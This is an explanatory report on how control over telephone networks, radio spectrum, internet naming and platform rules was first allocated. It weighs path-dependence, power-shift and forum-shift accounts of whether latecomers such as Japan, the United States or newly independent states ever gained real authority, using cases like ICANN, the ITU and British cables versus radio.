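# Who governed the telephone, radio spectrum, internet names and online platforms, and whether latecomers ever gained control

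## What was governed, who ran it first and what counts as control

Every shared communication system needs rules about who may use it and on what terms. Telephone rules determine who may connect to whom and at what price, and radio rules determine who may transmit on which frequency. Internet rules cover which names exist and who holds them, and online platforms have rules about what people may post. In each system a fairly small group wrote the first rules: a telephone company, a conference of governments, a circle of engineers, the staff of a start-up. Many others had no part in it, including countries still under colonial rule, firms and users who arrived later, and members of the public who were not consulted.

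Scholars disagree about whether latecomers gained control. Some argue that the founders keep it because early arrangements become hard to change. Others argue that it moves to whoever grows rich or strong elsewhere, or that newcomers gain a part in decisions but little else. The question matters today because a few companies and governments hold a comparable position over artificial intelligence.

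### What there is to govern

A telephone is useful only if it reaches the people its owner wants to call. This makes interconnection important, which means joining networks so that calls can cross between them. A company that already serves most of a city can drive customers away from a smaller rival by refusing to connect with it. Prices need governing too. Few investors will lay a second set of wires down the same street, so a telephone company often has no competitor to hold its charges down. Calls between countries raise both problems, and governments dealt with them through the body they had founded for the telegraph in 1865, now the International Telecommunication Union (ITU). Its first telephone rules date from 1885, according to ITU's overview of its own history. They made five minutes the unit of charge and limited a call to ten minutes if other people were waiting for the line.

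Radio has a different difficulty, because two stations that transmit on the same frequency in the same area interfere with each other, and listeners may hear neither. To prevent this, governments first allocate a band of frequencies to a type of service, such as broadcasting or ships at sea, as an international conference in Washington did in 1927. A national regulator then assigns a frequency within the band to a particular station. Positions in the geostationary orbit, where a satellite keeps pace with the turning Earth, are also limited. The International Telecommunication Union, the union of governments that allocates frequency bands, makes the rules for these positions too.

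Computers on the internet find one another by number, and the Domain Name System translates between those numbers and the names people prefer. The names form a hierarchy that runs from right to left, so "example.org" sits inside "org", a top-level name. A single master list, the root zone, records which top-level names exist and which computers answer for each of them. Whoever edits that list decides whether a top-level name works for everyone who relies on the list. The engineers who designed the system understood that they were handing out authority. *The problem of future users* (Malcic, 2016) shows from their working papers that two of them defined a domain in 1982 as "a region of jurisdiction for name assignment". The job of editing the root zone now belongs to the Internet Corporation for Assigned Names and Numbers (ICANN), a Californian non-profit. Muldoon (2020) calls ICANN a hybrid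 because it is a private body that makes binding decisions on a matter of global public policy without a treaty, while the United States and a committee of governments still have significant influence over it.

A platform such as Facebook or YouTube carries what its users write and film, and its owner decides what may stay up. The rules cover matters such as threats, nudity and false claims about elections. The owner enforces them by deleting posts, showing them to fewer people or closing accounts, and hears appeals. The owner's power comes from running the servers and having the audience, rather than from controlling a scarce physical resource such as radio frequencies. A banned user can publish elsewhere but cannot take the audience along.

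| System | When the first rules settled | Who ran it | Who had no part |
|---|---|---|---|
| Telephone | 1885 for international calls; at home, varying by country | Private companies in the US, state post offices in much of Europe | Rival companies, subscribers, colonised peoples |
| Radio | 1906, with bands for each service from 1927 | Governments, 29 of them at the 1906 conference | States not yet independent |
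| Internet names | 1984, with ICANN from 1998 | Engineers working under US government contracts | Other governments, most later users |
| Platform rules | Mid-2000s | The companies, most of them Californian | Users, governments outside the US |

Each date marks roughly when outsiders had to start accepting the existing rules. Telephones and radio have both national and international rules, and a group can gain influence over one set without gaining any over the other.

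### Why a first arrangement lasts

A technology's founding allocation is the first settled arrangement of who makes decisions about it, who owns it and who may use it. A latecomer is a state, firm or group that had no part in that arrangement and sought authority afterwards. Latecomers can be rich and powerful. Germany and Japan, two of the world's largest economies, are latecomers to the institutions that the victors of the Second World War set up. Latecomers are also not a single bloc. The planner Sherry Arnstein warned in her essay on public participation that neither the powerful nor the powerless are of one mind. A government may win a say over radio frequencies from the founding powers without giving its own citizens a say.

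Founding allocations often last a long time. One explanation is path dependence, in which early choices make later alternatives harder to adopt, so an arrangement outlasts the conditions that produced it. The width of railway track is a standard example, which Puffert's *Path Dependence* traces to horse-drawn coal carts near Newcastle. George Stephenson knew a width of 4 feet 8½ inches from the mines there and kept it for his railways. Most engineers since have favoured a broader track, but new lines had to connect with neighbouring ones and new carriages had to fit existing rails, so every mile built to Stephenson's width made it harder to abandon. More than half of the world's railway routes now use it.

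*Increasing Returns, Path Dependence, and the Study of Politics* (Pierson, 2000) limits path dependence to processes in which each step down a path makes it harder to leave. Writers often use the term more loosely, to mean only that history matters. The narrower definition is more useful because it distinguishes path dependence from two similar things.

An arrangement may survive because nobody has much reason to disturb it, and leaving it may be no harder in its fiftieth year than in its first. Rixen and Viola (2009), in *Uses and Abuses of the Concept of Path Dependence*, distinguish institutions that simply stay as they are from those that grow more stable through their own workings. They argue that only the second kind is path dependent.

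The other is a founder that stays in charge because it is still the strongest. Its control rests on its markets, money or army, which lie outside the arrangement, so the current balance of power explains the outcome without reference to history. The two cases differ in what would happen if the founder lost that outside strength. The rules would soon change if they depended on it, whereas the founder would keep its privileges if the arrangement were path dependent.

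The United Nations Security Council comes close to a real-world version of this experiment. Its five permanent members are still the main Allied powers of 1945. Yet Lipscy reports in *Renegotiating the World Order* that Japan has outranked both France and Britain on one widely used index of national capability since roughly the 1970s. By 2010 Japan and Germany together paid about 20 percent of the UN's regular budget, against 3.2 percent from China and 1.6 percent from Russia. The permanent seats have not changed with these shifts in strength, partly because each permanent member can veto a change to the UN Charter.

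Scholars disagree about how to class that kind of protection. Pierson counts it as path dependence when people in authority use their position to rewrite the rules in their own favour. Rixen and Viola object that the balance of power among the parties may lie outside the institution. A workable compromise is to look at where the power comes from. An advantage counts as path dependence if it is built on something that exists only because of the arrangement, such as a veto, a chairmanship or the right to draft the agenda. An advantage built on a large domestic market does not count, because the market would exist anyway.

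### The ability to leave

A dissatisfied party's outside option is what it would get by leaving an arrangement and using or building another. Lipscy makes it the main explanation of why some institutions adjust to newcomers and others resist them for decades. In the early 1980s Japan demanded more influence in both the World Bank and the International Monetary Fund (IMF) and threatened to hold back money. It got its way much faster in the World Bank. Lipscy argues that Japan could credibly have taken its money elsewhere because many agencies can hand out development aid. It had no good substitute for the IMF, because stopping an international financial crisis calls for one lender with worldwide reach. On this account, institutions stay rigid despite widespread discontent only where leaving is unattractive.

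Founders can have outside options too, and often better ones. Voeten (2001), in *Outside Options and the Logic of Security Council Action*, models a superpower bargaining with states that hold vetoes. In the model, a superpower that can act alone or with an ally wins agreements that the others would otherwise have blocked, though usually not on the exact terms it wanted.

Leaving does not always force change, however. The United States left the UN's educational and cultural agency, UNESCO, in the 1980s after the agency refused to give big contributors more weight in its decisions. An American official had predicted that the threat to leave would speed up reform, but Lipscy dates serious reform to 1999. Brazil gained nothing by quitting the League of Nations over its failure to win a permanent seat on the League's Council, and it never went back.

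### Voice, vote, block and rule

Many disputes over whether latecomers "gained power" arise because people have different degrees of authority in mind. Four degrees are enough for the cases here. A party with a voice gets a hearing, one with a vote has a formal share in the decision, one with the power to block can stop a decision from taking effect, and one with the power to rule can make decisions that the founders must follow.

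*A Ladder of Citizen Participation* (Arnstein, 1969) ranked eight forms of public involvement in American anti-poverty and urban renewal programmes on a scale from manipulation at the bottom to citizen control at the top. Several of its examples show how easily a lower degree of participation can be mistaken for a higher one. At a meeting in New Haven, officials presented residents with a proposal they had not helped draft and took a "vote" by asking for a show of hands for and against a health clinic. This gave the residents only a voice. Poor residents with seats on a public board did have a vote, but the established elite could still leave them "outvoted and outfoxed" as long as it held the majority.

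Voice can sometimes change a decision. In Denver, planners wanted to teach poor residents to be better consumers because local shopkeepers overcharged them. The residents explained that the same shopkeepers gave credit and cashed their cheques, and the planners dropped the lessons in favour of new credit institutions. The change still depended on the planners' agreement.

A party that can block decisions but not make them can keep its position from getting worse, though it cannot take back what others received at the start. Blocking power is therefore more useful to founders, who usually like things as they are, than to latecomers, who usually do not.

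The right to govern may not bring control. The economics paper *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations* (Aghion and Tirole, 1997) distinguishes formal authority, the right to decide, from real authority, effective control over decisions. Shareholders, for example, have the right to elect a company's board but limited control over it, and the board may in turn follow the executives. In the paper's model, a superior who knows much less than a subordinate does best to approve the subordinate's proposal, because choosing something else could be worse. Latecomers with a majority of votes can likewise have only formal authority if the founders employ the engineers who draft the proposals.

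### Three tests of effective authority

Three questions separate effective authority from the formal kind:

- Can the latecomer act when the founder objects?
- Does the act change who gets what, whether money, frequencies, names or the right to post?
- Does the gain last, even after the founder has tried to undo it or get around it?

Suppose two islands lay a telephone cable with 100 lines, take 50 each and form an association to run it. Ten years later, three poorer islands ask to use the cable, and the association gives them voice by letting them speak at its annual meeting. Later they become full members with a vote each, so they outnumber the founders by three to two. Over the founders' objections, the newcomers pass a resolution that members should share the lines fairly. The resolution meets the first test but fails the second, because no line changes hands.

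The next year the three newcomers vote to take 30 lines from the founders, and the founders comply. Each founder now has 35 lines and each newcomer 10, so the second test is met as well. Then the founders lay a new cable under rules they alone write, and move their calls to it. The newcomers still hold their 30 lines, but hardly anyone is at the other end, so they fail the third test. The founders have made what scholars call a forum shift, moving the decision from a body where they lose votes to one where they do not. If the newcomers had owned the only beaches where a cable could come ashore, the founders could not have done this, and the gain might have stood for decades.

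If the founders had instead offered the 30 lines because they no longer needed them, the newcomers would have been better off, perhaps permanently, but they would have failed the first test. Real cases like this are common. Taylor's *ICANN See Clearly Now* describes how the US government, which created ICANN in 1998, gave up control of it in 2016. Such a withdrawal does not show that any latecomer could have forced it, or that one took the founder's place.

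It also matters whether the founder is a company or a state. A founding company lost when the United States broke up AT&T, its dominant telephone company, in the 1980s. The American government then became a strong advocate of reorganising the world's telephone markets, as *Theory before Policy* (2015) describes, so the change abroad had a founding state's support.

The first test can miss power that is not used openly. Pierson, drawing on an older debate about power in American cities, notes that where power is most unequal, nobody needs to use it openly because the weaker side expects to lose and does not try. A founder may also give in early because it can see that it would lose a vote, and the concession will look like generosity. In such cases, it helps to know whether the founder first resisted and what it stood to lose by holding out.

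This report rates each case below by the highest degree of authority that latecomers reached and by which of the three tests their gains passed.

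## The case that founders keep control

The argument that founders keep control began with economists studying why an industry sometimes settles on one product design and stays with it when a better one may be available. They argued that each person who adopts a product can make it more attractive to the next, an effect they call increasing returns. Pierson, a political scientist, applied the argument to institutions. If he is right, a founding allocation should become harder for latecomers to change with every year that people build on it.

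The best-known example is the keyboard. David (1985), in *Clio and the Economics of QWERTY*, describes how Christopher Sholes, a Milwaukee printer, rearranged the keys of his early typewriter to stop its type bars from jamming. By the 1890s other mechanisms had removed the problem, and some makers sold a layout with ten home-row letters that can spell over 70 percent of English words. The industry still converged on QWERTY. Touch typing had arrived in the late 1880s, and its first teachers used QWERTY machines. Typists then learned QWERTY because most offices had it, and offices bought QWERTY machines because most typists knew the layout.

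### Four ways a first arrangement hardens

Sunk costs are the simplest reason founders keep control. Suppose a telephone network costs $10 million to build and $1 million a year to run. Its owner will keep running it as long as customers pay more than $1 million a year, while a challenger must also expect to recover the cost of building. The founder can therefore survive on a price that would ruin a newcomer. Puffert regards this as the most trivial form of path dependence, since it ends when the equipment wears out. Investments in people last longer. Typewriter makers in the 1890s could change their keys cheaply, but typists could not easily retrain, so the makers adapted their machines to the typists. Pierson sees the same thing in politics, where people acquire skills and relationships that suit the existing institutions and would have to start again under new ones.

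Network effects arise when a product or rule becomes more useful as more people adopt it. Arthur (1983), in *On Competing Technologies and Historical Small Events*, imagines an island where cars arrive all at once and drivers may use either side of the road. If one side happens to get far enough ahead, everybody else joins it, even if it is not the better side. In Puffert's numerical version of Arthur's model, some buyers value technique A at 10 and technique B at 8, others have the opposite preference, and every ten adopters add 1 to a technique's value. While the two are close, buyers follow their own tastes. Once A is more than 20 adopters ahead, even buyers who initially preferred B choose A, and nobody chooses B again. Arthur (1989), in *Competing Technologies, Increasing Returns, and Lock-In by Historical Events*, concludes that ordinary taxes and subsidies cannot easily undo such an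 outcome.

When technologies improve with use, alternatives that nobody has tried are at a disadvantage. In another of Arthur's examples, A is worth 10 to its first user and gains 1 with every ten users, while B starts at 4 and gains 3 with every ten. They would be equal at 30 users each, and at 90 each B would be worth 31 and A 19. But the first user picks A, which makes A slightly better for the next user, so later users also pick A and B stays at 4.

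The economists Stan Liebowitz and Stephen Margolis objected that the owner of B could sell it cheaply to early users and recover the money later. Pierson accepts that this may happen in markets but doubts that it happens much in politics. Nobody can patent a better constitution, and a politician who bears the burden of switching today will probably leave the benefits to a successor.

Sunk costs, network effects and learning make change difficult, while a veto over amendments lets a founder block even a change that would be easy to make and that most members want. According to Pierson, people may write rules that are hard to amend because they fear that their rivals will one day hold office, or because they need to convince others that they will keep a promise. A king, for example, might give parliament control over taxes so that his subjects dare to invest. These rules make some forms of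 cooperation possible, but they also bind people who had no part in making them.

### The urn model

David and Pierson both illustrate the argument with a Pólya urn, which holds red and black balls. Someone draws a ball at random, puts it back with another of the same colour, and repeats. If each ball stands for a place in a system of governance, such as a seat or a frequency, then the probability that the founder or the newcomers get each new place equals the share that side already holds.

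If each side's chance of winning a new place equals its current share, a founder with 3 of 4 places has a 3 in 4 chance of winning the fifth. Winning it raises the founder's share to 80 percent, and losing it to the newcomers cuts the share to 60 percent. The newcomers could gain a majority by winning the first three new places, but the chance of that is only 1/4 × 2/5 × 3/6, or 1 in 20. As the total grows, each new place changes the founder's share less, so the share settles down.

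Pemantle (2007), in *A survey of random processes with reinforcement*, gives the rule for where it settles. If the founder starts with *a* places and the newcomers with *b*, the probability density of the founder's final share *x* is proportional to *x*^(*a*−1) × (1−*x*)^(*b*−1). With 3 places against 1, the density is 3*x*², and the area under it from 0 to ½ is (½)³. The founder therefore ends below half in 1 case in 8. The same calculation for larger totals gives these results:

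| Founder's starting places | Share if newcomers win the next place | Chance that the founder ends below half |
|---|---|---|
| 3 of 4 | 60% | 1 in 8 |
| 6 of 8 | 67% | 1 in 16 |
| 12 of 16 | 71% | 1 in 57 |
| 30 of 40 | 73% | about 1 in 1,900 |

All four founders start with 75 percent and on average finish with the same share. The larger the starting total, the less the outcome varies around that average.

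A given reform has more effect early on, for the same reason. Suppose an outside authority gives the newcomers two extra places. If the founder has 3 places of 4, this makes the sides equal, and the founder's chance of ending with less than half the places rises from 1 in 8 to 1 in 2. If the founder has 30 of 40, the two extra places raise that chance from 1 in 1,900 to about 1 in 460.

In the basic urn, both colours usually end up with a share. David cites a theorem by Arthur and two colleagues for a version in which the advantage of size grows without limit. One colour's share is then certain to approach 100 percent, and the early draws largely determine which colour.

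### Votes and seats in international organisations

Many of the states that founded the main international bodies after 1945 have since lost ground to others, so these bodies are a good place to look for the effect. Lipscy compares the large economies' shares of votes in the International Monetary Fund with their shares of world output. Germany, Italy and Japan, defeated in the Second World War, had fewer votes than their economies would suggest for more than half a century, while the Fund's original members tended to have more. Output is not the only possible measure, since the Fund's formulas also count trade and currency reserves. But the countries with the largest holdings have negotiated those formulas among themselves, and actual votes do not always follow them. This is fairly close to the urn, in which places already held help decide who gets more.

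Senior jobs in international organisations follow a similar pattern. In 2012 France had 337 high-ranking officers and Germany 260. Japan had 49, fewer than Australia with 101 or Canada with 161. Lipscy attributes some of Japan's shortfall to language and the risks of leaving a Japanese career. He also notes that many headquarters are in France and the United States, and that staff tend to prefer recruits with backgrounds like their own, so early appointments influence later ones.

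The UN Security Council is the clearest case of an amendment rule keeping founders in control, because each permanent member can veto a change to the Charter. Lipscy thinks there is a strong case for admitting new permanent members, such as Japan, Germany and India, but repeated attempts at reform have failed.

Founders did not keep their advantage everywhere. Lipscy finds no bias towards original members in the voting rules of the Council of the European Union. In the World Bank, votes and informal influence have often closely matched economic strength and financial contributions. The Bank and the Fund came out of the same conference in 1944, so being a founder cannot by itself explain why the Bank adjusted faster than the Fund. Lipscy's explanation is that members had good alternatives to the Bank but not to the Fund, which implies that founders' advantage depends on whether members have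 good alternatives.

### How engineers' habits shaped internet governance

Malcic looks for a founding effect in the daily work of the engineers who ran the ARPANET, the US military research network that the internet grew from. They numbered computers in the order they joined, so the University of California, Los Angeles, was 1 and Utah was 4. Each site kept its own list of names for the others. When an engineer proposed a standard list in 1971, a colleague begged her not to impose programmers' "midnight decisions" on all future users. The engineers eventually agreed to have the Network Information Center in California keep the official list. Its head, Elizabeth Feinler, was still tracking sites on handwritten sheets in 1973.

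Over the next decade the engineers looked for a system that could take in any number of newcomers and hide the accidents of its history. They put broad categories such as "edu", "com" and "gov" at the top of the name hierarchy. Whoever ran a domain had authority over everything beneath it until they delegated a part to someone else. The master table of top-level names went to Feinler's centre in December 1984. The centre became InterNIC in 1993, and ICANN took over InterNIC's responsibilities in 1998. Malcic argues that the engineers' routines helped make ICANN possible, although the engineers had not set out to create a governing body.

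Malcic's documents show that a central list and delegated authority existed well before ICANN. They are weaker evidence that the list and the delegation led to its creation. He accepts that the pressures of the 1990s also mattered, including the need to break up a monopoly on registering names and to settle disputes with trademark owners.

Some early choices did not last. Users stopped seeing the numbers, and a rule that put a "responsible person" in each organisation in charge of network passwords soon failed. Many of these people were vice-presidents who forgot the job or refused to do it, and by the end of 1986 the engineers had given it to the administrators of individual computers. Malcic's history is therefore better evidence for path dependence in the form of the system than for lasting control by its founders. The hierarchy is still in place, but Feinler left the centre in 1989 and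 its functions passed to other organisations.

### What the urn leaves out

In the urn model, every new place has to go into the same urn. Real latecomers can sometimes start another one, such as a rival telephone company or a separate satellite system, which makes the founder's share of the old urn matter less. The figure of 1 in 1,900 holds only if latecomers cannot do this.

Marengo and Zeppini, in *The arrival of the new*, call Pólya urns "closed world" models because the list of competitors never changes. They begin with Fred Hoppe's version, which has one black ball that adds a ball of a new colour whenever it is drawn. The chance of drawing the black ball falls to 1 in 100 by the hundredth draw and keeps falling, so the early colours usually stay dominant. In their own version, each successful new colour also adds another black ball, so new colours arrive in clusters and some overtake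 the leaders. A founder is safe in these models only if newcomers become rarer over time.

Small changes in how new places are shared out matter too. Bernard Friedman studied an urn in which every draw also adds some balls of the other colour. Pemantle reports that the two colours always end up equal, even if each draw adds 1,000 balls of the colour drawn and only one of the other, though at that ratio it would take longer than any institution has existed. If each draw instead added three places for the side drawn and one for the other, a founder with 30 of 40 places would see its share fall from 75 percent to about 63 percent on average by the time there were 160 places. Setting aside part of every expansion can therefore reduce a founder's share without taking away any of its existing places.

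Survival alone also does not show what caused it. A company that has led its market for a century may owe this to its head start or to being better every year. *Inferring cumulative advantage from longitudinal records* (2023) proves that for any model in which success reflects talent, a path-dependent model predicts exactly the same record over time, and vice versa. A longer record would not settle the matter, so cases in which a founder has lost its outside strength are more informative.

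Even the QWERTY example is disputed. Puffert reports that Liebowitz and Margolis showed the experiments favouring the rival Dvorak keyboard to be dubious, and that they cited studies putting its advantage at 2 to 6 percent at most. Kay (2013), in *Lock-in, path dependence, and the internationalization of QWERTY*, found that each member of the QWERTY family was a highly efficient adaptation to its users' needs. If so, the layout may have lasted largely because it worked well. David himself presented the story as an illustration and left open how common such lock-in is.

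Scott Page (2006), in an essay also called *Path Dependence*, goes further and shows that increasing returns are neither necessary nor sufficient for path dependence. Limits on space or money can also produce it, because one choice rules out others. This strengthens the case that founders keep control where places are scarce. A state that holds one of a fixed number of council seats keeps others out of that seat, whether or not it becomes more valuable over time.

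## The case that control passes to those who gain power elsewhere

The political scientist Stephen Krasner argued in *Global Communications and National Power* (1991) that founders have not kept control of communications after growing weak, as they would have if old arrangements were too hard to change. He studied broadcasting, the radio spectrum, telephone and telegraph links between countries, and remote sensing (observing the Earth from satellites). He found that earlier rules had constrained states little, and that the rules changed when new technologies changed which states were strong and what they wanted.

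### Choosing between two systems that both work

Countries are rarely tempted to cheat on communication rules, because a country that secretly switches to a standard its neighbours do not use only cuts itself off. Many explanations of international cooperation start from the fear of cheating, which is a greater problem in agreements such as those on tariffs. Two countries may both gain from lower tariffs, but each would gain more by quietly keeping its own, so they need an institution to watch them.

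*Interests, Power, Knowledge* (Hasenclever, Mayer and Rittberger, 1996), a review of research on international rules, explains Krasner's view that the main difficulty is choosing among several workable arrangements that each favour different countries. An outcome lies on what economists call the Pareto frontier if nobody can do better unless somebody else does worse. Krasner claims that countries rarely struggle to reach this frontier in communications but fight over where on it they will end up, and that national power largely decides the result.

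He used a game in which a couple want to spend the evening together, but one prefers the theatre and the other prefers dancing. In a telephone version, a founding state and a latecomer must each choose between system A, which suits the founder's equipment, and system B, which suits the latecomer's. The first number in each cell is the founder's payoff, and the second is the latecomer's.

| | Latecomer chooses A | Latecomer chooses B |
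|---|---|---|
| Founder chooses A | 3, 2 | 0, 0 |
| Founder chooses B | 0, 0 | 2, 3 |

Once both have chosen A, or both have chosen B, neither gains by switching alone, so the game itself does not determine which system they use. Krasner describes several ways a powerful state can determine it. It can keep weaker states out of the talks, so that nobody proposes B. It can also move first. If the founder has already built its network to system A and the latecomer believes the founder will never rebuild, the latecomer gets 2 by choosing A and nothing by choosing B.

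A powerful state can also change the payoffs. If the founder threatens trade penalties that would reduce the latecomer's payoff from B by 4, the latecomer would lose 1 even if the founder joined it on B. A is therefore better for the latecomer whatever the founder does.

The ability to leave also matters. If the latecomer could build a separate network worth 1 to it, it would still accept A, which is worth 2. If the separate network were worth 2.4, the latecomer would reject a permanent A, and the founder would have nobody to call. The founder would then have to offer something better, such as using A and B in alternate years, which is worth 2.5 to each side. A founder who bargained hard could hold out for A in six years out of ten, which would give the latecomer exactly 2.4 and the founder 2.6.

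In this example, influence need not grow in step with strength. As the latecomer's alternative improves from 0 to 2, the founder has no reason to concede anything. Beyond 2, every further gain of 0.1 wins the latecomer one more year in ten. A rising country could therefore see the rules stay the same for decades and then change a great deal within a few years. A deal may also become impossible. If leaving is worth 2.4 to the latecomer and 2.7 to the founder, they need 5.1 between them to stay, but a shared system produces only 5, so they will separate.

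### How well the cases fit

In Krasner's account, states developed no common rules for broadcasting and remote sensing, where power was very unequal and they disagreed even on basic principles. The stronger states, he writes, "have simply done what they pleased". States did set up common rules where power was more balanced and they needed to coordinate. They fought little over the radio spectrum before the 1970s or over telecommunications before the 1980s, because they mainly wanted to avoid interference and incompatible networks. Conflict grew when new technologies gave them more to gain from one arrangement than from another.

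Testing this argument requires a measure of power that is independent of the outcome. If a state counts as strong because it got its way, the theory cannot be proved wrong. The size of a country's economy is one independent measure, and by that measure Krasner's claim does not always hold. Japan became the world's second-largest economy without gaining a matching share of votes in the International Monetary Fund or a permanent seat on the Security Council.

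Lipscy explains such cases by the lack of a good alternative, an idea he takes from industrial organisation, the branch of economics that studies how markets shape firms' behaviour. Just as a firm with many competitors has to keep its prices down, an international institution with many competitors has to keep its members content, because they can get the same service elsewhere. The competition may come from another institution, a deal between two governments, a government acting alone or a private company.

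In Lipscy's game-theoretic model, economic growth helps a latecomer only if it raises the value of leaving an institution. Krasner's argument and the argument from path dependence can then both be right, about different institutions. The strongest evidence for this is that the World Bank responded to Japan faster than the International Monetary Fund did. Lipscy stresses in *Explaining Institutional Change* (2015) that the two have identical membership and internal rules, so these cannot explain the difference. But the two organisations do different work, and something about that work other than the value of leaving might also matter.

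A threat to leave also has to be believable. In 1926 Brazil and Spain announced that they would quit the League of Nations over permanent seats on its Council. The Council's permanent members offered both countries "semi-permanent" seats, which they could hold for as long as the League's Assembly kept electing them. Both refused, but Spain later changed its mind and stayed, while Brazil left and gained nothing.

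Under Lipscy's theory, a satellite consortium should share power more widely as rivals appear, because any group with enough money can launch its own satellites. Katkin's *Communication Breakdown?* describes one such consortium, Intelsat, as the operator of the world's first global satellite system. A single naming system such as ICANN's should resist sharing power, because even a very rich country that kept a separate list of internet names would risk cutting its users off from users elsewhere. The theory would be in doubt if the founders of a satellite consortium kept control despite strong rivals, or if a naming system gave up control when nobody had a good alternative.

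### British cables and American radio

A latecomer's alternative can improve suddenly when a new technology does the same job as the old one. This happened in long-distance telegraphy after the First World War. Before 1907 every message between continents travelled by undersea cable, and British companies owned most of the cables. Headrick's *Radio Versus Cable* puts their share at 56.2 percent of the world network in 1908. Many foreign cables also passed through Britain or its colonies, which allowed the British government to read, censor or stop other countries' telegrams. It first did so during the Anglo-Boer War of 1899 to 1902.

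France and Germany tried to build rival cable networks around 1900. Headrick calls the attempt hopeless because cables cost too much and British ships could cut them in a war. The two countries were like a latecomer in the game whose separate network is worth very little.

Radio changed this. Guglielmo Marconi, whose company was British, opened the first transatlantic radio stations in 1907, in Ireland and Nova Scotia. Such stations were enormous, and one that France built after the war had an antenna on 16 towers, each nearly as high as the Eiffel Tower, and used as much electricity as a small town. But a pair of transatlantic stations cost up to $4 million, compared with $7 million for a cable, and took much less time to build.

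After the war the American company General Electric and the US Navy pushed Marconi's company out of the American market and founded the Radio Corporation of America (RCA). By 1923 RCA carried 30 percent of the telegraph traffic across the North Atlantic and 50 percent across the Pacific. The countries with few cables had by then built far more radio capacity than Britain:

| | Share of world's undersea cables, 1908 | High-powered long-distance radio, 1923 |
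|---|---|---|
| Britain (for radio, the British Empire) | 56.2% | 700 kilowatts |
| United States | 19.5% | 3,400 kilowatts |
| France | 9.4% | 3,150 kilowatts |

The cable figures understate the American position on the busiest route, because two American firms already owned the most heavily used Atlantic cables. But the United States was well behind worldwide.

Headrick's explanation reverses the usual argument about sunk costs. An existing network can protect its founder from rivals who would have to build their own, but it also gives the founder less reason to build the next technology. The British government was short of money and already had cables to its colonies, so it hesitated to subsidise radio. France had few cables and invested heavily in radio to get around the British ones. In the United States, demand was high and investors had money to spend.

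Power from elsewhere clearly mattered too. Marconi's company had the technology and a head start, but it could not keep the American market against a large domestic manufacturer and the US Navy. The United States did well on the three tests of effective authority. It acted against a British company's interests, took traffic and revenue, and kept its gains through the next change of technology, although the giant stations did not survive that change.

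That change began in 1924, when Marconi showed that short radio waves could cross the world. A shortwave transmitter cost a twentieth as much as a long-wave station of the same reach and used a fiftieth of the electricity. The British Post Office's shortwave service to Australia charged a twelfth of the cable price. Within six months, the Post Office's shortwave services had taken 65 percent of the cable traffic to India and Australia. RCA, which owned no cables, profited from the shift to shortwave.

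Britain's main cable group announced that it would close, and the government merged all of the country's overseas telegraph businesses so that radio income could pay for the cables. It kept even barely used lines, at an estimated cost of $2.5 million a year, because radio was easy to overhear. During the Second World War, British cable messages stayed secret, while the radio traffic of Britain's enemies was regularly read. The United States had therefore ended Britain's dominance without taking over the British system, which still provided the secret communication that mattered most to its owner.

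### Governments and consolidated networks

Krasner's argument concerns states that bargain with each other. In *Happy anniversary, Alexander Graham Bell. What have we learned in 150 years?* (2026), a Brookings Institution commentary, Tom Wheeler, a former chairman of the US Federal Communications Commission, makes a related argument about governments and the companies that run networks. He sees a pattern in which a new technology starts out open, a few companies consolidate it, and society eventually has to rebalance power.

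The telephone is his main example. In exchange for running the only network in its area, a telephone company had to connect with others and serve everyone without discrimination. Without anyone planning it, these duties later let researchers who began to link computers in the late 1960s use the telephone network instead of building their own.

Governments fit the idea that control passes to those who are strong elsewhere, because their power comes from law and territory, which exist whether or not the network does. A company that dislikes a large country's rules cannot leave without losing its customers there. But in Wheeler's own history, search engines, social media companies and other businesses grew on top of the open internet and became gatekeepers in turn, while policymakers largely left them alone. Public rules for one layer of the network did not prevent private control of the next.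 Wheeler also sets no deadline for governments to act, so a long period without rules cannot prove him wrong. He wrote the piece to urge early action on AI, so even he does not regard good rules as automatic.

A government's strength does not determine what it will want, either. *Theory before Policy* lists power, technology, ideas and domestic politics as four common explanations for changes in how governments organise world markets. The United States was a leading power in telephony both when it tolerated AT&T's monopoly and when it broke the company up. A shift in the balance of power between countries cannot explain that change, so an account of it has to include American politics.

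### Who gains when power moves

Even if the theory is right, most latecomers may find little comfort in it. Britain lost its dominance in cables to a country that was already richer. Indians paid less to send telegrams by shortwave, but they did not gain control of the service, because the traffic had moved from a British company to the British Post Office and India was still a colony.

Power can also spread from one country to only a few others. Hasenclever and colleagues report that the evidence mostly contradicts an earlier theory that common rules need a single dominant state to maintain them and decay as that state declines. They note that several sets of rules formed without one. Duncan Snidal, a political scientist, argued that a few large countries can take over the job, as the United States, Japan and Germany did in his example. Each cooperates because it knows the arrangement might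 collapse if it stopped. A small country would then face three dominant states instead of one.

Krasner allows one exception, which is that rules can themselves give weak states some power. Because the ITU gave each member state one vote, rich countries could not completely ignore poor ones when they discussed radio frequencies and satellite positions. Kai-Uwe Schrogl tested Krasner's observations in a 1993 book on satellite communications and, according to Hasenclever and colleagues, confirmed most of them. The dominant countries had accepted principles of equality because they assumed that only the detailed rules would have any effect. Weaker countries then rallied around those principles to press for reform. But Schrogl concluded that the reforms would not have happened if those countries had not also become materially stronger.

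## The case that latecomers gain seats but not control

Krasner acknowledged that one vote per state gave poor countries some power in the ITU. More pessimistic critics doubt that such votes keep their value, arguing that founders admit newcomers to a body once it matters less, or make it matter less once the newcomers have joined. The latecomers then have formal authority over matters that the founders decide elsewhere.

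In *Money, magic, and machines*, Mansouri (2023) applies this kind of argument to the ITU from the 1970s to the 1990s. State telephone operators had long charged businesses and long-distance callers extra to keep local and rural service cheap, and the ITU's rules protected them from competition. Newly independent countries in Asia and Africa wanted the same system. But engineers from industrial countries ran the committees that wrote the technical standards, and government delegates mostly approved what the committees had decided. While poor countries were pressing their demands, large companies and the US government were turning telephone service into a commodity to sell on open markets. Mansouri concludes that the ITU helped spread this market system to the countries that had resisted it.

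Mansouri blames multinational companies at least as much as founding states, and her history is not simply one of founders against latecomers. The European state operators, whose governments had created the ITU, also lost influence. The United States, which did most to overturn the old system, was itself a latecomer to the ITU. It joined the convention only in 1934 and stayed out of the telephone rules until 1973. Its success fits Krasner's argument about strength gained outside the institution as well as it fits Mansouri's.

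### Four ways to empty a seat

Founders who keep losing votes can move the decision to a body with different voting rules, which is called a forum shift. Newcomers may then join that body on the founders' terms, because staying out would mean going without the service. Mansouri's example is Intelsat, a satellite consortium that the United States promoted in the 1960s and in which members' votes depended on how much they had invested. Intelsat settled the terms on which its members used space, while the ITU's frequency board only recorded the frequencies they occupied.

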